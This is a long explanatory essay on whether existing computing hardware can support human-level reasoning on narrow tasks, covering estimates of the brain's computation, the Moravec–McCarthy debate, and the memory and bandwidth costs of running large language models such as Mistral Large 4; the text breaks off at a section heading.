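# Whether existing computing hardware is enough for human-level reasoning on narrow tasks, and what gap remains

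## The question and the quantities it turns on

Forecasts of artificial intelligence have long relied on estimates of how much arithmetic human thinking requires and when computers will be able to perform as much. One view is that the chips in today's data centres can already support human-level reasoning on narrow, well-defined problems, and that AI still falls short mainly in how much material it can consider at once and in how widely and for how long it can keep learning. If so, a better algorithm could use existing hardware immediately, a situation forecasters call a compute overhang. Otherwise, progress will depend on building more chip factories and power stations.

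The view packs together three claims, which need separate tests:

1. Present chips can run a system that reasons as well as a person on a bounded problem (the running claim).
2. Present chips can train such a system in the first place (the training claim).
3. What is still missing lies in context length and scope of learning, and not in hardware (the gap claim).

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A chip might be able to run a program that would take more computing to produce than anyone could ever afford. Or the missing piece might be a longer context, which would still be a matter of hardware because a longer context takes up memory. The gap claim is the boldest because it concerns what more chips would fail to achieve.

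### Which human, and which problems

"Human-level" means little unless we specify whether the comparison is with a typical adult, an expert in the subject, or the best person in the world. On a hard mathematics problem, these levels are so far apart that a system could outperform nearly every adult and still do worse than most professional mathematicians.

The time allowed also matters, because a slow computer with unlimited time and enough memory can finish any calculation that a fast one can. The running claim is therefore meaningful only if the system must answer at roughly a person's pace. The most useful standard is an expert's performance in roughly an expert's time, because a typical adult fails most competition problems, so matching that level proves little, and few practical uses require the best mind in the world.

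Narrow reasoning means solving a bounded problem that is fully stated at the start and has an answer somebody can check. A competition mathematics problem qualifies because its statement takes a few lines, it doesn't depend on recent events, and a grader can tell whether the solution is right. A system could excel at such problems and still be useless in a new job, which requires more than narrow reasoning. Nobody gives a newcomer a complete statement of the task, much of what she needs to know exists only in colleagues' heads, and she is more useful in her third month than in her first because of what she has learned.

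The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, illustrated this unevenness by comparing human abilities to a landscape that growing computing power floods. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction are on the peaks. Narrow reasoning, in his terms, belongs in the foothills.

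### What the machine does

A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula computed in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. A language model is a neural network that takes in a string of tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

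Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The network predicts the next token in a passage, a program compares the prediction with the actual token, and each weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good. Later rounds of training use similar small adjustments to reward correct answers to set problems. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

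Inference is the use of the trained network. The model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. A reasoning model works on a problem in the same way, and may write pages of working before it gives an answer. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Everything specific to the task, including the question, any documents and the working so far, has to fit inside it. Because the weights no longer change, the model loses whatever falls outside the window unless the surrounding software has saved it and puts it back.

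Two units with similar names measure the computation a task requires and the speed of the hardware. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives examples of both. ResNet-152, a network that recognises objects in photographs, uses about 10¹⁰ (ten billion) FLOP to classify one image, and its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much. The V100, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000, can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At full speed, it could classify an image in a ten-thousandth of a second and train the network in a little over a day.

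For language models, two rules of thumb convert size into FLOP:

- Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight. The model multiplies by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. ("Active", because some designs use only part of their weights for any one token.)
- Training takes about 6 FLOP per active weight for each token of training text. Making the prediction costs the same 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error costs about 4 more, since the computer must find both how each weight should change and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before.

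A hypothetical model with 100 billion active weights uses 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to produce an answer of 10,000 tokens, including its working. A V100 can do that much arithmetic in twenty seconds. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy the same chip for about 1,900 years. Training therefore takes as much arithmetic as three billion answers, so evidence for the running claim gives little support to the training claim.

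The twenty-second estimate is also partly unrealistic, because at two bytes per weight the hypothetical model needs 200 gigabytes of memory, and a V100 has at most 32. Carlsmith says explicitly that his figures assume enough memory and fast enough data transfer to keep the arithmetic units busy, and that FLOP/s alone can't be used to determine which real computers would match a person. He mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the memory to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his simulated brain and so had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. The rules of thumb also leave out the computation needed to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the context.

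### Enough, and enough for whom

A bicycle workshop with ten frames and twelve wheels can build six bicycles. More frames would not help, but two more wheels would allow a seventh bicycle. Wheels are the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output if the workshop had more of it and the same amount of everything else. Beyond twenty wheels, frames become the binding constraint.

Unlike the parts of a bicycle, the inputs to AI research can partly replace each other. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that if computing power sets the pace of AI, a funder should dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that computer power was indeed "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the day, and built a toy model to show what he meant. In the model, a researcher and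 a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs a million times the power of the first year's workstation. A thousand researchers, each with a workstation, have the necessary hardware in year 20. If half of them are dismissed and the money saved is spent on machines, the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers left it is ready in year 17, and with ten, in year 14.

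Moravec did not believe the last case. He thought ten people could not get through enough trial and error in the time, however good their machines, so at some point in the series the main shortage becomes researchers rather than computers. Hanson replied that the model still lacked its most important part, a function giving the rate of successful trials for any combination of people and computing power. Without it, nobody can say where that point is. The gap claim today lacks the same function. Hardware can be *sufficient* for a task, meaning that some program could do the task on it, and still be *binding* on progress, because researchers with twice the chips would run twice the experiments and might find that program sooner. Showing that hardware is not the gap therefore requires more than showing that there is enough of it to run the finished system.

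Whether existing hardware is enough also depends on how many people want to use the system. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Moravec predicted early on that large computers at the factory would do the training and each customer's copy would arrive already trained. But each running copy needs its own arithmetic and memory. If one reasoning system needs one chip to keep pace with a person, a single chip is enough to show that existing hardware can run it, but a country with a million such chips can serve only a million users at a time.

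Cost is another gap. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of human brainpower, but he expected nobody to use them for work that millions of people could already do for less than the machines' $20 million price. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race, about ten billion times as much, around 2049.

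### Where the question came from

Moravec and his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, began this argument in the 1970s. Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in stereo and found it hopelessly slow. McCarthy thought the field lacked ideas rather than computing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and held that existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". When a computer needed a great deal of calculation to match a person,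 he took that as a sign that its programmers did not understand the task.

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and used the falling price of computers to project when they would match it. By comparing the retina with computer vision programs, he arrived at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), which he expected home computers to reach before 2030. His historical evidence was that the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and that machines began to read text and recognise speech once it rose. Hanson also objected that the fields in which progress had followed hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, were the ones many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, and there was no particular reason to expect faster chips to help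 with those.

The dates in these forecasts change surprisingly little when the estimate of the brain's computing power changes. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his estimate rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second. In the mid-1980s he predicted that a $10,000 machine would have enough computing power by 2020 or 2030. He later assumed the brain was ten times as demanding, but still predicted that a $1,000 machine would be enough by about 2030. When hardware prices fall exponentially, even a large error about the brain shifts the date by only a few years, but falling prices don't offset an error about software in the same way.

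Both forecasters knew that software was needed. Kurzweil called hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", and in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) he expected engineers to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, chiefly by copying the brain's design. Critics doubted this step. Jaron Lanier complained in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto* that faith in ever faster chips made researchers complacent, when the problems that processors have to solve also grow impressively. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or an equivalent created from scratch. According to a summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought a detailed understanding of the brain unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*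 (2015) makes perhaps the most damaging objection, which is that Kurzweil argues software is improving fast but never measures its progress in years or against that of hardware, so he gives no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

By 2020 the V100 had roughly the speed Moravec called for, at ten times his price, if an instruction and a FLOP count as about the same. No human-level machine had appeared. This supports the critics, but it hardly supports McCarthy's confidence in old computers. A 1-MIPS machine would need about 190 billion years for the hypothetical training run above. A very different program might have needed far less time, but nobody has written one.

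In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec comes close to granting the narrow version of the claim. He writes that the opinion that hardware is already sufficient and only conceptual problems remain "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is preposterous for sensing. Eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to interpret it.

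## How much computation the human brain performs

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computation on the retina alone. For his 2020 report, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a machine to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, whether or not the machine resembles a brain. One of his examples is getting a perfect score in six hours on new problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition.

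### Counting the brain's signals

The method he trusts most, which he calls mechanistic, counts the signals that pass between brain cells and estimates how many FLOP each one requires. A neuron sends electrical pulses, or spikes, down a branching fibre. Each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron, where an arriving spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. When that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving cell fires a spike. The strength of the synapse, called its weight, determines how much one spike changes the voltage.

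A cell contains far more machinery than this. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside it can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals it sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces the signals can leave out the rest. The main calculation then has three factors:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
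| Spikes through synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

The brain's synapse count comes from about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The average firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed, some of whom used 100 spikes a second. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second, and they probably overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Energy gives a firmer limit. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he estimated the actual average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16.

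The low estimate of one FLOP per spike reflects the simplest account of a synapse, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage when a spike arrives. This addition can be done at low precision, since most estimates put the information in a synaptic weight at a few bits. The high estimate allows for complications, such as the gradual opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOP per spike.

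The table also assumes that a synapse requires no computation when no spike is passing through it. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem with current computers, and he is probably right that the brain doesn't work this way, but an estimate for current computers has to include these updates.

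Determining when neurons fire also takes computation. A simple model, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or around 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. Both estimates fall within the range in the table. Carlsmith expects learning to fit too, because many of the processes involved are slow, though he counts it among the larger uncertainties. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little computation because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

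He is least sure about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, because they seem to do some calculation themselves. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each apply a threshold to their own 100 inputs before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. But a computer may have to redo the calculation on every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. With hundreds of branches per neuron, this could multiply the low-end estimate by 100 or more.

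### Three other routes

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scales up. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10⁹ calculations a second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement, and recent neural networks that predict its output use something like 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times the size of the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain, and scaling up the newer networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The result can vary by a factor of 100 million with the choice of retina model and scaling rule, so the method does little to settle how much computation the brain performs.

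Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The middle case in his shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), assumes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation and that it occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More and less generous assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He calls the two assumptions "very made-up", so the estimate's agreement with the mechanistic range deserves little confidence.

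The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the brain's computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, calculates 1.6 × 10²², but he uses an energy per bit less than half of what the formula gives. An ordinary FLOP erases several bits. If each erases eight, a perfectly efficient computer running on 20 watts could perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

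This ceiling would hold only if the brain computed by erasing bits, as a chip does. In theory, a machine can compute while erasing almost no bits, and simulating such a machine with ordinary FLOP could take more than 10²¹ a second. Still, the brain seems too inefficient to come near the ceiling. Sandberg cites a simple neuron model in which a network loses about one bit per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits a second, which physically requires less than a billionth of a watt. If the model is even roughly right, the brain's computing requires, in principle, only a tiny fraction of the 20 watts the brain uses.

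The communication method, which Carlsmith treats only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. It assumes that a well-designed machine has no more arithmetic capacity than its wiring can supply with data. AI Impacts measured communication speed by how many links in a random network a computer can follow per second. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link, they put the brain at 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ links per second. Top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link per second, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, made a looser comparison with the V100 chip and found the brain's communication no better than the chip's, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Supercomputers and single chips have different ratios of computation to communication, and nobody knows which of them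 the brain resembles.

Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that matching it would take more than 10²¹. Ten V100 GPUs running at full speed would provide 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His estimates are personal judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low numbers.

He sets memory and data transfer aside, and also cautions that the right software "may be very hard to create". For example, biologists have had a map of the connections between the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. A shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be the main obstacle.

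### Could a gaming computer do it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, argues for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates the computing power needed to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, assuming people have known how to build one for about three years. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound and gives 75% odds that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a graphics card capable of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run such an AI at human speed.

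He lowers the mechanistic estimate by using smaller figures for synapses and firing rate. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵ because he traced the larger number to an unexplained figure in a talk and several roundings in the same direction. AI Impacts' count of roughly 2 to 3 × 10¹⁴ supports his choice. He also uses a firing rate of 0.1 spikes a second, close to Lennie's figure for the cortex, instead of 1. Allowing some margin, he estimates that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second.

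His next step, one FLOP per spike, has less support. He points to a model in which the synapses on a dendrite do little more than logical ANDs and ORs, which would take less than a FLOP, but he strongly suspects that real synapses do other things as well.

He then divides by about another 100, a factor he says he is stating "without justification". His idea is that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers in a few steps but would take thousands of times as long if it simulated every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

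The 10¹⁴ figure does not depend on this factor, because the earlier steps already bring the total to 10¹⁴ or less. The factor provides the safety margin. If a spike through a synapse takes 100 FLOP, the total rises to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, and only the unjustified division by this factor brings it back down to what one card can perform.

Byrnes later illustrated the idea with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a perfect imitation needed 3 gigahertz, about 120 times as much. That ratio is close to the 100 by which he divides his estimate. However, modelling a neuron with one FLOP per spike is already a rough imitation that leaves out nearly all the chemistry, so his estimate may include much of this reduction before he divides. A further hundredfold reduction would mean replacing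 whole groups of neurons with something that needs less computation, but nobody knows what most of those groups compute, and even the rough imitation of the console needed eight times the original's clock speed.

Unlike Carlsmith, Byrnes also estimates memory. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. He guesses that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would compress to 100 gigabytes and that it holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. A person's share would then take up about one gigabyte, and the whole cortex would store at most 10 gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits every second for 25 years also comes to 10 gigabytes.

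In June 2024 Byrnes raised the memory limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes says the correction hardly affects his conclusion, but it does affect the part about a single card. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the old amount fits on one card and the new amount would need five. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, which is enough to read the old amount 100 times a second but the new amount only ten times. On speed, Byrnes replies that most human memories lie dormant until something triggers them, so a machine need not read everything for each thought, though it would still have to store it all.

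Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware and read a draft, objected that compact storage requires more computation. A phone book without alphabetical order or index tabs takes up less room, but finding a number in it means reading the whole book. On this view, the brain spreads a modest amount of knowledge over 100 trillion synapses so that it can use only the few it needs at any moment, and compressing that knowledge into 10 gigabytes would increase the number of operations.

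A reply beneath the essay estimates the hardware needed if the synapses stay spread out. Graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when they multiply full tables of numbers, and a table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Including the zeros and updating the table 100 times a second would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Fetching the weights would require 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take 100 RTX 4090s.

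Byrnes answers that if the brain's large storage saved computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3 does. He estimates that if the brain runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a thought that uses a tenth of the cortex for 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much. But GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and at the usual 6 FLOP per weight the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, which cuts its advantage to a factor of three. If the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s, which he also allows, the brain has the advantage by about the same factor. The comparison therefore can't settle whether the brain's storage saves computation, even if a pass through GPT-3 is like a thought. Byrnes did lower his odds a little after hearing from Cannell.

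### The case for a larger number

Some estimates are far higher. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a million times Byrnes's figure. They were estimating the chances of AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, which is much harder than solving bounded problems. They are also very uncertain how closely such an AI would follow the brain. They give 80% odds that it would need between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which is within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate in either direction.

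The most concrete evidence for estimates as high as 10²¹ FLOP/s comes from a simulation of a single neuron. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. This took a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith estimates would need 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the extra computation was needed to capture that receptor's effects.

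This figure is the computation needed for one way of imitating a neuron, and Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network could probably do the same. We can also infer little from it about what the neuron contributes to thought. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. The team proposed a better test, in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task thought to need a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

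Estimates of the brain's computation rise steeply with the amount of biological detail included. In a 2008 study of copying brains into computers, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave figures from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows individual molecules. Most participants at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

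Copying a brain can take much more computation than matching what it does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal processes that cause those outputs, down to a chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

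A simulation is enough for human-level reasoning on narrow tasks if it also gives the right answers to problems it has never seen. Estimates at the level of proteins or molecules therefore matter little here unless those details affect the answers, and nobody has yet shown whether they do. Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details matter among the field's central unsolved problems. They also report that the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips, rather than processing speed, so Carlsmith's figures may leave out the tighter limit.

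### Enough, but perhaps more than enough

Carlsmith compares his method to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough to build a bridge like it, though a better engineer might manage with 20,000. Likewise, a sound estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain would show that some program could match a person with that much computing power. Other programs might need less, and the estimate would not help in finding any such program.

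The brain's total computation could be far more than a narrow task needs. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person has to use general-purpose machinery for a job that needs very little computation. Christiano has remarked that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess better than any human. Byrnes checked this comparison and found it plausible, because a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

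Christiano also expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its capacity. Carlsmith did not investigate this. If hard mathematics were one of these tasks, a machine with much less computing power than the brain could not do it as fast as a person, however good its software.

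## What it takes to run a reasoning model on present chips

The size of a language model is enough to calculate how much arithmetic it does. The amount is well below most estimates for the brain, whose operations nobody can count directly. But large models need a lot of memory, which largely determines which machines can run them.

### From memory to token

A chip keeps a model's weights in memory next to its arithmetic units, which can hold only a tiny fraction of them at a time. To produce a token, the chip turns the latest token into a list of several thousand numbers and works through the layers in order, reading each layer's weights from memory as it needs them. Each layer also has an attention step, which relates the latest token to the earlier ones using stored results called the KV cache. The software then picks the next token using the probabilities from the last layer. The chip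 has to read the weights again for each token it produces.

Many of the largest models use only a small share of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The experts' specialties emerge in training and needn't match human subjects such as law or chemistry. The chip doesn't run the other experts, but it has to keep them available because the router may pick them for the next token.

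Mistral Large 4 is a recent model whose size is public. The French company Mistral released its weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so anyone can download and run it. The model has 1.05 trillion weights and sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts, plus one that all tokens share. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), 49 billion weights are active for each token, or 52 billion including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

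At 2 FLOP per active weight, each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. Generating 50 tokens (about 37 words) a second therefore takes 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is 1/200 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match the brain, and half the low end of his main range.

Maier reports that Mistral Large 4 came tenth of 23 models on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so it is not one of the strongest. The leading closed models may need much more arithmetic per token, or less, but their developers publish too few details of their design to tell.

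### Memory runs out first

At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 4 takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. To generate each token for a single user, the chip must read the 49 billion active weights, or 49 gigabytes, so generating 50 tokens a second requires about 2.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives specifications for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. Dividing them by 72 gives the resources of one chip, which can be set against the needs of one user:

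| | One user at 50 tokens a second | One GB200 chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1,050 GB | 186 GB | 6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.5 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.001 |

The arithmetic figure assumes that the chip works half as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 4-bit numbers for which Epoch AI gives its speed. Memory is the first resource to run out. Once six chips hold the model, bandwidth limits how fast a single user can get tokens, and nearly all the arithmetic units are idle. The chip can perform about 600 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, but each byte supplies one weight, which needs only 2 FLOP.

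A chip can process all the tokens of a question together, so it fetches each weight once and uses it thousands of times. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 separate passes through the model, because each token depends on the ones before it. Epoch AI estimates the time for each stage by calculating how long the arithmetic and the data transfer would each take, then using the longer of the two, since they can overlap. By this method, arithmetic limits how fast the model reads a question, and bandwidth limits how fast it writes an answer.

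### Sharing each reading

Operators use the otherwise idle arithmetic units by batching, which means producing tokens for many users at once. The chip fetches a set of weights and applies it to every user's token before fetching the next set.

Epoch AI calculated how response time grows with the number of users for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion weights, on a full GB200 rack. They stored each weight in 4 bits and gave every user an 8,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer. Fetching the weights for the answers takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. Each user adds only about half a millisecond for reading their own KV cache. A hundred users therefore wait 918 milliseconds for their answers, and 800 users wait 1,268 milliseconds, which is 38% longer.

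The gain stops at about 870 users, when the arithmetic units are fully occupied. With 25,000-token questions, it stops at about 130 users because attention requires much more arithmetic.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less from small batches, because different users' tokens use different experts. If 32 people use Mistral Large 4 and the router picks experts at random, their tokens together use about 64% of the experts, so the machine reads about 14 times as many weights as it would for one person. With 870 users, it reads nearly all the weights at every step, but each user's share is only about 1.2 gigabytes per token, compared with 49 for a single user.

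Another technique, speculative decoding, produces more than one token per pass of the large model. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, as if they were part of a question, and keeps those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple writing speed for a batch of a given size, but that the overall gain is closer to 1.6 to 2 times because reading the questions takes as long as before.

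Real machines fall well short of these ideal speeds. Epoch AI compared their calculations with 111 test runs of an earlier Kimi model and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their bandwidth, and that each token took a further 5 milliseconds. The corrected calculations put a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 at about 400,000 tokens a second, enough for 8,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. The same rack's advertised arithmetic speed equals that of only 720 brains, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain.

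The test runs come from a public benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. The benchmark reports tokens per second per user separately from tokens per second per chip. There is a tradeoff between the two, because larger batches lower the cost per token but, beyond a certain size, make everyone in the batch wait longer.

### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the format divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scaling factor that fits those values to the range of the group's weights. Halving the bits per weight roughly halves the memory the model needs and the bytes the chip must read for each token.

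People can now download Mistral Large 4 in several sizes:

| Version | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | Just over 1,000 GB | Eight data-centre chips |
| 4-bit | About 610 GB | Four B200 or B300 chips |
| 2-bit | 298 to 378 GB | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | One desktop computer with 512 GB of memory |

The smallest versions of the model can run outside a data centre. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that a team at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran it on an Apple computer with an M3 Ultra processor and 512 gigabytes of memory. Neither the 8-bit nor the 4-bit version would fit in that memory, so the team must have used a more heavily compressed one. The model produced about 15 tokens, or 11 words, a second, which is several times as fast as people speak. At that speed, the calculations with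 the weights alone take only about 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

The Apple example shows that a desktop computer can run a program of this size at a useful speed, but the compressed program may not reason as well as the original. Lautier notes in *Mistral Large 4* that nobody has published measurements of how much the strongest compression reduces quality.

Even 4 bits may be too few for some work. Mistral reported that the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3 performed worse on contexts longer than 64,000 tokens, and recommended the 8-bit version for them. It gives a similar warning about the smaller Mistral Small 4. Long reasoning fills the context, so quantization may do the most harm on the hardest problems, which tend to need the most reasoning.

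The savings also depend on the chip. On Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3 takes up less memory but runs no faster than the 8-bit one. The newer B200 runs the 4-bit version considerably faster because it has circuits designed for 4-bit arithmetic.

### A gaming card, a server and a rack

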